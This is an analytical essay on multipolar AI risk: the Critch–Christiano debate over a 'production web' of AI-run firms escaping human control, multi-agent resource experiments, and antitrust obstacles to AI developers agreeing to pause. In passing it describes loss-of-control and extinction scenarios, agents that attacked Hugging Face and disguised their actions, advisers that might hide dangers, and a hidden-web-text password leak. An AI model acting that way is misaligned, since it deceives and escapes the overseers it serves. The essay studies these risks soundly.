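An AI agent that obeys every law can still contribute to harm. Suppose two delivery companies let AI agents run their businesses, and managers at each company review the agents' important decisions. If both companies keep these reviews, each earns $10 million a year. If only one drops them, it works faster and earns $13 million, while its slower rival earns $4 million. If both drop them, unnoticed mistakes pile up and each earns $7 million. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by dropping the reviews, so each ends up with $7 million instead of $10 million. Neither company has broken the law, but the mistakes also harm people outside the companies who had no say in dropping the reviews.

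Andrew Critch thinks competition like this could eventually cause people to lose control of the economy and then to die. Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman, who also worry about AI catastrophes, argued with him at length online about whether harm on that scale could happen if each AI system served its owner well.

### Critch's argument

Customers want AI systems that do what they ask, so companies have good reason to develop them. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch expects developers to face strong economic, social and political pressure to sell such systems instead of keeping them for themselves. Many companies and governments would then have powerful AI systems that serve them well.

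Competition pushes each owner to supervise less. Critch imagines a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to check in less often. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree on this. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

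Critch also expects the law to be too slow. A fast automated economy would become too complicated for people to follow, and courts find it easier to punish a harm when one party is responsible. He does not want to replace the law, and he thinks existing legal norms are much better than the alternatives computer scientists tend to propose. But he doubts they could keep such an economy stable, because people could not monitor it fast enough. Software would have to do much of the monitoring, under rules people had worked out beforehand.

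Critch therefore wants more research on cooperation and governance, including computational social choice, which uses algorithms to combine many people's preferences into a group decision. He scored research areas out of 10 for how much they help to prevent human extinction. He gave computational social choice 7, research on holding AI systems and their makers accountable 8, and preference learning, which teaches a system what people want, 1. He argued that progress in preference learning mostly brings products to market sooner and leaves governments less time to negotiate treaties.

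Most of these steps are plausible when the losses are ordinary. A board might well put up with losing $3 million a year, as each delivery company did. It is harder to believe that owners would keep giving up oversight until the result killed them.

### The production web

Critch tried to show how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post. In his main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, in a network he calls the production web. They sell people plenty of cheap goods. They also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

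American antitrust law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, so it is hard to bring a case against companies that keep cutting prices. In one version of the story, countries with loose rules attract more of these companies and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. By the time people realise the companies are no longer working for them, everyone depends on the companies and nobody can stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans cannot survive.

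Critch tells the story several ways, with managers automated first in one version and engineers in another, because he thinks the order doesn't matter. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI system would achieve little if a competitor took its place.

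The companies could not get that far without breaking today's laws. Low prices may be a good defence to an antitrust claim, but not to a charge of poisoning a town's drinking water. So the story could happen only if governments also stopped enforcing environmental and criminal law, or repealed it. Critch gives some reasons they might, such as competition between countries and the risk of civil war if they tried to shut the companies down.

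### Whether the systems serve their owners

Christiano replied that the AI systems in the story are failing the people they work for. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, so a system that served them would tell them what was happening and put as much effort into securing air and food as into building factories. He accepted that an aligned company would also be fully automated, trade in the same network and produce as efficiently as it could, but said it would still hand over the proceeds when its owners asked. He would call a company plainly misaligned if it kept its owners locally happy while drifting away from what they wanted. On this view, the story is dangerous to the extent that single-system alignment has failed.

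Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. The automated chief executive was following the board's instruction to go faster, and each small loss of control looked worthwhile given what competitors were doing. He said the boards had failed to bargain with each other, and that a system could be loyal to its own board without being able to arrange a deal with all the other boards.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about words, since Critch was willing to call the systems imperfectly aligned. But they also disagree about what happens once the board has been warned. Christiano's objection is convincing if the system hides the danger, or if the board could end the danger by giving a different order. If the system gives a clear warning and competition still keeps the board from slowing down alone, a more honest system will not help, and the competing boards need a way to make and enforce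 an agreement.

Another commenter pointed out that a company can also raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live. An AI system that pursued only the share price would harm them while making them richer. This is a fair criticism of how companies define their goals, but environmental law and taxes already exist to deal with this kind of harm.

Critch also claimed that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate better with each other than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked for an example, noting that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free would lose business to American manufacturers that charged for theirs. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. However, ordinary companies can make that kind of deal too, so it doesn't explain why production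 would escape human control.

Christiano was also less confident than Critch that the market would produce well-aligned systems. Customers may be content with a system that pleases the board and passes every audit people can understand, even if it is misaligned in ways they have not noticed. In that case, companies will stop paying for alignment research too early.

### What it costs to keep human values

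Critch's story also depends on owners who care only about growth outcompeting owners who care about people. Christiano thinks this would happen extremely slowly. He said that if everyone else saves 99% of their income on average and one person saves 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The simplest calculation gives a smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return and lives on their investment income, wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved. When the world's wealth grows 10,000 times, the wealth of someone who saves a fraction s of their income grows by a factor of

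10,000^(s ÷ 0.99)

| Share of income saved | Growth of the person's wealth | What remains of their original share |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 95% | about 6,900 times | 69% |
| 91.5% | about 5,000 times | 50% |
| 25% | about 10 times | 0.1% |

Someone who saves 95% loses about 31% of their share, so Christiano's argument is stronger than he claimed. He estimated a loss of half, which would require saving only about 91.5%. But someone who spent from their capital, using 5% of their total wealth each year while others used 1%, would lose half their share in about 17 years, however fast the economy grew.

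The bottom row of the table shows a limit to the argument. Christiano put the world's present savings rate at about 25%. People who kept saving at that rate among others who saved 99% would become ten times richer but keep only a thousandth of their original share. To keep more of it, they would have to save far more, and someone who now spends 75% of their income could not live equally well on 5% until their income had grown 15 times. Christiano replies that AI would make the economy grow so quickly that a small fraction of its wealth could pay for rapidly rising living standards for everyone. Critch agrees that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he worries about the early years, when several powers are racing each other.

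In those years, differences in savings may matter less than differences in speed. Suppose human oversight lowers a company's growth rate by a tenth. When its unsupervised competitors have grown 10,000-fold, it will have grown about 4,000-fold, and its size relative to theirs will be 40% of what it was. If oversight halves its growth rate, it will have grown only 100-fold, and its relative size will be 1% of what it was. Christiano's argument therefore works only if supervision slows growth only slightly. He accepts a version of this point, saying that keeping human values would be a small disadvantage unless aligning a single system turned out to be hard.

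He also pointed out that taxes already move much more wealth from high savers to low savers than these differences in saving would, and that wars have moved even more. The outcome also depends a great deal on what governments do, because a government that still controlled its territory could tax the fastest-growing companies to pay for everyone else.

### Whether governments would act in time

Shulman argued that a few governments could prevent this scenario. He put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing are even more concentrated. These governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

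His figures understate his case. The $130 trillion adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but China's $14 trillion does not. Without that adjustment, the world economy was then worth roughly $85 trillion, so the two groups produced nearly two thirds of it.

Shulman then added AI advisers to his argument. If alignment works well enough that a government's AI system doesn't mislead it about approaching extinction, its leaders will learn from the system that an unregulated race could kill them and everyone else. They would then have a strong personal reason to regulate their own companies and bargain with rival governments, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. They could also give up some growth and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He made one exception, that AI might let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

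Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more societies this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3% at most. In the scenario he gave in his reply, leaders never see a moment that calls for a bargain, because a group within one society comes to prefer efficient business to human values too gradually to alarm anyone. The group makes its country more productive, so the rival country copies it. By the time leaders in either country object, they have too little power to reverse the change.

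This is a weakness in Shulman's picture, because governments respond better to emergencies than to slow trends. But the AI advisers he envisions should be good at spotting slow trends, and Critch does not say why leaders would ignore repeated warnings that they were losing control. One reason may be that, as with climate change, leaders believe the warnings but leave the burden of acting to someone else. Shulman thinks a threat to leaders' own lives would motivate them more, as the threat of nuclear war has.

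Another commenter replied with a faster story, based on Critch's example of two countries that automate their military retaliation. In the commenter's version, each government hands military decisions to an AI system that is trying to serve it. The systems are good at most things but bad at bargaining. Each one commits itself to immediate retaliation, tells its government, and persuades it in good faith that this is the safest strategy, so neither government knowingly takes an enormous risk. Then something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too quickly for people to intervene.

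Shulman doubted that governments would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so incompetent at this one task, since a system trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast how likely they are to destroy its own country. The commenter replied that leaders might see the system outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume it was good at this one too, especially if a rival was about to deploy its own. Even testing whether the system could bargain might require research on cooperation between AI systems. This is a good argument for such tests, even if one thinks the war is unlikely.

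Shulman conceded that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, but he thought they probably wouldn't. He expected reasonably honest and helpful AI systems to remove most of the danger.

### Who should improve the institutions

Christiano agrees that institutions matter. He described improving them in anticipation of the changes AI will bring as one of the most important ways to make the world better. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do this, or that the work would look much like AI research. Among technical projects other than alignment, he preferred making AI systems better at tasks that would help guide society, such as negotiating and drafting agreements.

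Others in the discussion suggested leaving the problem to the AI systems. If each system served its company well, the systems could design a way to cooperate, since all the companies would gain. Critch thinks relying on this would be a terrible idea, because people who have not studied these questions themselves will be unable to check the systems' answers. He wants systems that are transparent and visibly fair to outsiders from the beginning, so that other companies and governments have less reason to fear them and race against them.

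The two positions are partly compatible. A treaty that limits training runs needs diplomats, but engineers must develop a way for each side to check what is happening inside the other's data centres. Similarly, incident reports need lawmakers, as well as engineers to build logs that agents cannot alter. Christiano's point is strongest about the agreements themselves, because a better voting algorithm will not persuade two governments to negotiate if they refuse to.

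### Agents that share a resource

Experimenters can test a small version of Critch's claim by giving several agents harmless instructions and a shared resource. In GovSim, a 2024 set of simulated fishery, pasture and pollution experiments, even the best models often exhausted the resource. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Draining the Energy Commons*, 2026) looked more closely at when this happens and whether the agents could have avoided it.

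In each test, four copies of the same language model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed an electricity customer that produced more than it needed by day and less at night. Each agent could store energy in its customer's battery, add energy to a shared reserve, draw from that reserve, or cut its customer's demand. It was told to keep its own service running, and its instructions did not mention protecting the reserve. The agents could not talk, trade or see what the others gave and took.

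The reserve refilled itself as a fish stock does, fastest when it was half full. If its capacity is 100 units and it can replace at most 10 in a round, it replaces 10 when it holds 50 units but only 6.4 when it holds 20. If agents together take 12 units a round, the reserve shrinks every round, and once it is below half full, each refill is smaller than the last.

The researchers varied how fast the reserve refilled, so that demand was below, equal to, 10% above or 20% above the maximum refill. In the first two cases, the average reserve stayed at or above its most productive level. In the other two, all three models drew it down too far. With demand 20% too high, they requested on average between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum refill in each of the first 12 rounds, and the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. Later, the agents needed more backup energy and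 had damaged the reserve's capacity.

The agents could have prevented this by cutting some of their own use, even though demand exceeded the maximum refill. The researchers calculated how a planner would act to get the best service for the whole group, and how four selfish users would act if each planned properly for itself. Both calculations assumed that service in the next round was worth 95% as much as service now, and in both the reserve lasted. The models behaved more like selfish users who cared much less about the future.

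Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a system-level alignment failure, because no single request for energy would look wrong to someone testing one agent at a time. That is a good reason to test agents in groups, but the result supports Christiano at least as much as Critch. In the delivery example, each company acts sensibly for itself and both lose, whereas these agents failed at their own instructions. Even a purely selfish agent would have left more in the reserve if it had planned further ahead, so better planning might solve the problem without any new rules. A follow-up could test this by giving each agent a forecast of the reserve's decline. If the agents then cut their use, bad planning was the cause, but if they kept draining the reserve because they expected the others to, they would need an agreement.

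*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gave five agents sharing a GovSim fishery a way to make such an agreement. In each round, the agents chose how much to catch, discussed rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. A rule could fine an agent for taking too much, move resources between agents or remove an agent. In one set-up, the fishery could only just keep all five agents alive, and in another, its catch alone could not support them all.

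The agents readily wrote rules that would have saved the group, including rules that removed members, but then voted those rules down. This resembles Critch's boards, which all want a deal but never sign one. However, the agents were voting on whether to sacrifice one another, and people might reasonably refuse to do that too. A vote on an ordinary catch limit would be a closer match for companies deciding whether to slow down.

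Even agents that want to conserve a shared resource may be unable to do so alone. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent that holds back is quickly overtaken by others that take more. Their examples include agents that spend from the same prepaid account for an online service, and energy-trading agents that share a reservoir or transmission line. They recommend monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. Studies of fisheries and pastures have found that communities can sustain a shared resource with these measures.

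### Designing the rules as well as the agents

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, generalizes this advice. Agents already share computing power, public databases and open-source code, which they can overuse or neglect. The paper argues that training a model to respond well to people does not solve this problem, so researchers should test the model together with the rules it works under.

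Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concentrate on sanctions, because a rule has consequences only when someone enforces it, but they caution that one agent's penalty can provoke a chain of retaliatory penalties. Agents therefore need to understand why they were punished, and the punishment should come from a legitimate authority, fit the violation and be reversible. The researchers want experiments that vary the models, the resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways to repair a mistake.

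An earlier experiment offers some support. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argued in *Institutional AI* that alignment in groups of agents depends largely on whether their surroundings make compliance worthwhile. In their experiment, automatic fines reduced market-sharing, while a written prohibition did not. But the fines came with warnings and advice on how to recover, so the experiment cannot show whether agents need legitimate and reversible penalties or just large ones.

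Some researchers have modelled groups of agents on companies. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that companies do not assume their employees are loyal, and instead divide up the work so that people check each other. It did the same with agents by controlling what information each could see, and reports good results across 474 small writing and editing projects. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found that the failures recorded in 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems fit almost perfectly into the standard problems of running an organisation. That makes management research a sensible place to look for remedies, but very broad categories can fit almost any failure, and a good fit does not show that the remedies work on software.

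Séb Krier, a specialist in AI governance, argues in a 2026 essay that aligning models is necessary but "arguably insufficient", because some people will build careless or malicious agents whatever everyone else does. He also notes that systems of agents have an advantage over human institutions, because their designers see and control far more and the agents cannot leave for a competing system.

A firm can stop its own agents from leaving, but that advantage largely disappears between companies. In the production web, the firms move to countries with looser rules. Most of the evidence for institutional design comes from systems that one team controlled completely, but in Critch's problem nobody controls all the companies. A regulator, a marketplace or a treaty could impose shared rules, but somebody first has to persuade competitors or governments to accept them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues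 add that people should have a say in the values in such rules, even if AI systems eventually design and run the institutions.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes running matched groups of agents under different institutions. His seven principles include accountable authority, human direction and the ability to criticise and correct decisions. He also describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, as a place where researchers could change the rules and watch the effects. Experiments like these could inform the dispute between Critch and Christiano if they also varied the models. If a better model prevented the harm under any rules, that would favour Christiano, and if even the best models caused it until the rules changed, that would favour Critch.

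### What would change their minds

Extinction cannot be the test, so each side needs earlier signs.

| Question | Evidence against Critch | Evidence against Christiano and Shulman |
|---|---|---|
| Can well-aligned systems still ruin their owners? | Better models stop the harm without new rules | Owners get accurate warnings, want to stop, and still lose out together |
| Is human oversight expensive? | Closely supervised companies keep their market share | They steadily lose it to unsupervised ones |
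| Will governments act in time? | Major powers agree on limits before a disaster | Leaders trust their AI advisers' warnings and race anyway |

Critch said he would put more effort into alignment if the biggest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. They are still trying, but the intrusions of 2026 show that trying is not enough. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was mainly a single-system failure, as Christiano would expect. It also fits Christiano's warning that commercial incentives may not produce safe levels of alignment.

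OpenAI has admitted gaps in its monitoring. This gives Critch some support, because a company under pressure from competitors might well neglect monitoring. But nobody has shown that competition caused the gaps, and a company with no rivals can also be careless.

Pricing software offers clearer evidence of harm without misalignment. At the German petrol stations, it served its owners well while drivers paid higher prices. This confirms that aligning each system with its owners does not protect outsiders, but not Critch's larger story, in which the owners suffer too. Regulators could also still change the software.

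Governments have a mixed record. The export controls on two of Anthropic's models show that a government can act quickly against a leading developer. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and by mid-November Congress had not passed the bills on blocking dangerous models and on hacking by agents. These delays do not show that leaders would ignore a clear and trusted warning of extinction, because they had not received one.

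Shulman's argument also requires that leaders can believe what AI systems tell them. Governments cannot yet assume this, because some of OpenAI's agents disguised what they were doing. An AI adviser that hides its own mistakes might also hide the danger it was supposed to report. Even people who expect governments to bargain successfully therefore have a strong reason to work on single-system alignment first.

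## Antitrust limits on safety agreements between AI developers

Critch listed antitrust law among the reasons competing boards might fail to agree to slow down. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers publicly backed slower progress, and within a week four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement. The law they rely on protects customers from competitors who agree to offer them less, but gives little weight to other people whom a slower pace might protect.

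### Why a safety agreement can look like a cartel

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each race to release a more capable model or slow down to test it. The table shows how many billions of dollars each would earn in a year after paying for any accidents.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| A races | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

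A and B are in the same position as the two delivery companies in the earlier example. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $5 billion instead of $8 billion. Appeals to conscience have not changed this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

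An agreement to slow down would be worth $3 billion a year to each developer. But the same table could describe two hotels deciding whether to keep their rates high. A court cannot tell from the payoffs whether the developers gain because they have fewer accidents or because their customers have no better alternative.

Suppose customers prove that slower progress cost them $4 billion. American courts triple antitrust damages, and the customers can collect the whole $12 billion from A, which has no right to recover a share from B. If A estimates a one-in-four chance of having to pay, its expected cost is $3 billion, which cancels its gain from the agreement. The agreement might also have prevented $20 billion of harm to outsiders, but nobody would pay A for that.

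### Four kinds of cooperation, from least to most risky

| Cooperation | Probable analysis in a US court | Probable position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on vulnerabilities | Rule of reason; lawful if the information is technical | Lawful if it reveals no commercial plans |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason; unlawful if used to exclude rivals | Usually lawful if open, transparent and optional |
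| Joint testing | Rule of reason; riskier for unreleased models | Exempt if market shares are small; otherwise the firms must justify it |
| Agreed pause in training or release | Serious risk of per se illegality | Probably forbidden unless it meets four strict conditions |

If developer A discovers that hidden text on a web page can make its agent reveal passwords, it can warn developer B without disclosing anything about its prices or plans. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that their statement covered technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures. The warning would carry more antitrust risk if A added that it was delaying its next model by three months.

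Competitors can misuse a safety standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court upheld a judgment against one of them. A court reviewing an AI standard would likewise ask who wrote it, what evidence supported it and whether a small developer could meet it.

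OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. Testing earlier would catch more dangers before they reach the public, but it would also show each developer what its rival was about to launch. An outside laboratory could reduce this problem by running the tests and reporting only the dangers it finds.

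The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason. It also limits companies' liability to actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they notify the government in time. In the example, this limit would cut A's expected cost from $3 billion to $1 billion, so the agreement would be worth making. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would probably not cover a pause.

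Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how a pause might work. In their scheme, evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They resume after someone has investigated the danger and the model meets a safety threshold.

Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a joint commitment, a court may see a plain restriction of output and apply the per se rule. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order a pause. That is easier to defend, but it resembles the hub-and-spoke arrangements in the pricing cases. Every developer would know that one company's failed test stops the others'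 work, and a court could infer from this that the developers had an agreement with each other.

Courts may reject safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would do better to argue that a pause improves competition, for example because customers cannot judge a model's safety and would buy more if they trusted it. The Court accepted in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that college football needs some agreement between teams, but AI companies already sell their products without such an agreement.

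It is still uncertain how a court would rule on a safety agreement between developers. Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because most of the danger falls on people who are not party to any transaction. Provance, Lamorte and Medvene (2026), in *Tech Antitrust Litigation*, find that the rule of reason increasingly prevails in private cases against technology companies. But a developer's lawyers may not want to spend years in court settling the question.

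### The position in Europe

Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, specifically covers agreements that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to pause AI development would also limit technical development, even though it would hold back a possible danger rather than a safety improvement.

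EU law has an explicit exception that American law lacks. An agreement is lawful if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used these conditions to approve an agreement between manufacturers to stop making the least efficient washing machines. It counted both the reduction in pollution and buyers' savings on electricity as benefits.

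That decision is probably the best European precedent for a pause, though the manufacturers kept competing on price and quality. A pause by all the leading AI developers could fail the last condition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to society also count only if the product's consumers largely overlap with the people who benefit. The overlap is complete if a pause reduces the risk of human extinction, but if it mainly protected a few hospitals from hacking, most of the model's customers would gain nothing. In either case, the companies would have to prove the benefit and judge for themselves whether they met the conditions before a regulator or court looked at the agreement.

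### The calls for a slowdown

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The signatories asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development.

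Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives his two main reasons as AI's growing role in building better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed slowing development rather than halting it. The first step he proposed was to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's.

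Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and wrote that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Altman later said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then revealed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or stop development.

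A public offer to hold back can cause legal trouble even if no rival accepts it. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a maker of newspaper inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war. Unlike Valassis, Amodei openly asked for the government's help in his essay and gave safety reasons, but a developer that publicly offers to pause if its rivals do should still expect comparisons with the Valassis case.

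### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) gives the case number as 3:26-cv-10693. The proposed class covers individuals in the United States who bought paid subscriptions from 12 September onwards. The plaintiffs want damages and an order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing and training, or release dates, which would still allow each company to slow down by itself.

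According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It alleges that Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' responses were the acceptance. It also treats his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

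The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* lost after they all received the same letter and complied with it. A public essay could serve the same function as that letter, but "pace the frontier" is less specific than the letter's demand for a set minimum price. It leaves open how much slower each company should go and for how long. The companies may also have had independent reasons to slow down. OpenAI had paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it might have done so even without competitors. The private talks could matter more than the essay if documents show that the companies discussed release dates.

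The argument about the waiver is weak. A company unsure of the law should ask, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together. The subscribers themselves do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Proving a loss will also be difficult. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which consumers said Google's search agreements had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers sued only six days after the alleged agreement, so there was little time for it to deprive them of any improvement. To get an order against future conduct, they need to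 show only a threatened loss, so that part of their case is more promising.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

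### Checking that a pause holds

Each developer would want proof that its rivals had stopped. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so an auditor could look for a large training run by checking how much computing power each company used.

Suppose an agreement allows each developer 10 million chip-hours of training a month. A training run on 50,000 chips would use 1.2 million chip-hours a day and exceed the limit on the ninth day. Chips could keep signed usage records that their owner cannot alter, and an auditor could compare these with the data centre's electricity use. The auditor would find it harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, or to find an undeclared data centre. A developer could also improve its models with better methods that need little extra computing.

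Even an imperfect check could persuade developers to keep to a pause. In the table, a developer that secretly races earns an extra $2 billion a year, or about $170 million a month. If the auditor catches it after a month and its rival starts racing again, its income falls to $5 billion a year instead of $8 billion, so cheating would probably lose it money.

A price cartel also becomes stronger when its members can check each other's prices, so verification doesn't make the agreement lawful. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, including notification, verification and consequences for cheating, also help prove that competitors made an agreement. The subscribers' lawyers could use the same usage records that reassure B as evidence of one.

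Careful design could still help an agreement under the rule of reason, though it would make no difference under the per se rule. For example, using an auditor that reports only whether each developer has kept to the limit would stop the developers from learning about each other's research.

### Guidance, a safe harbour or an order

The quickest remedy is for the Justice Department and the FTC to say what they consider lawful. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Stanley Woodward, who runs its Antitrust Division, has said that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

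Guidance on shared warnings and joint tests is useful, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of a scheme to support petrol prices did not give the oil companies immunity. Even if the Justice Department had approved of the slowdown, the four subscribers could still have sued.

A statute could stop such lawsuits. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat information or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI companies that share information on loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt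 to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, and Bloomberg's source said the Banks-Schiff proposal had been added. As described, the proposal would protect a warning about a dangerous model but not an agreement to stop building one.

For a pause, Felstead suggests amending the NCRPA to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review, and could be used only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

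Felstead considers a government order the cleanest solution. If a law required developers to stop when their models reached a specified level of danger, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The government could set the limit without relying on an agreement between the companies, and would enforce it using usage records. Anthropic's draft bill would do this for individual models by letting a judge suspend them.

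The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives participants a defence to antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. But Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI, so neither a new statute nor this power looks likely to produce a pause soon.

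### Safety as a pretext

Opponents of an exemption think the developers want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they accept that properly structured safety talks can take place. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he evidently distinguishes guidance on the law from an exemption to it. Some smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would entrench the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

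There is some precedent for suspecting agreements of this kind. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the equipment it was supposed to develop. The carmakers settled without admitting this. AI developers would also benefit commercially from a pause. They could spend less on training while subscribers kept paying, and no participant would have to fear that another was about to release something better.

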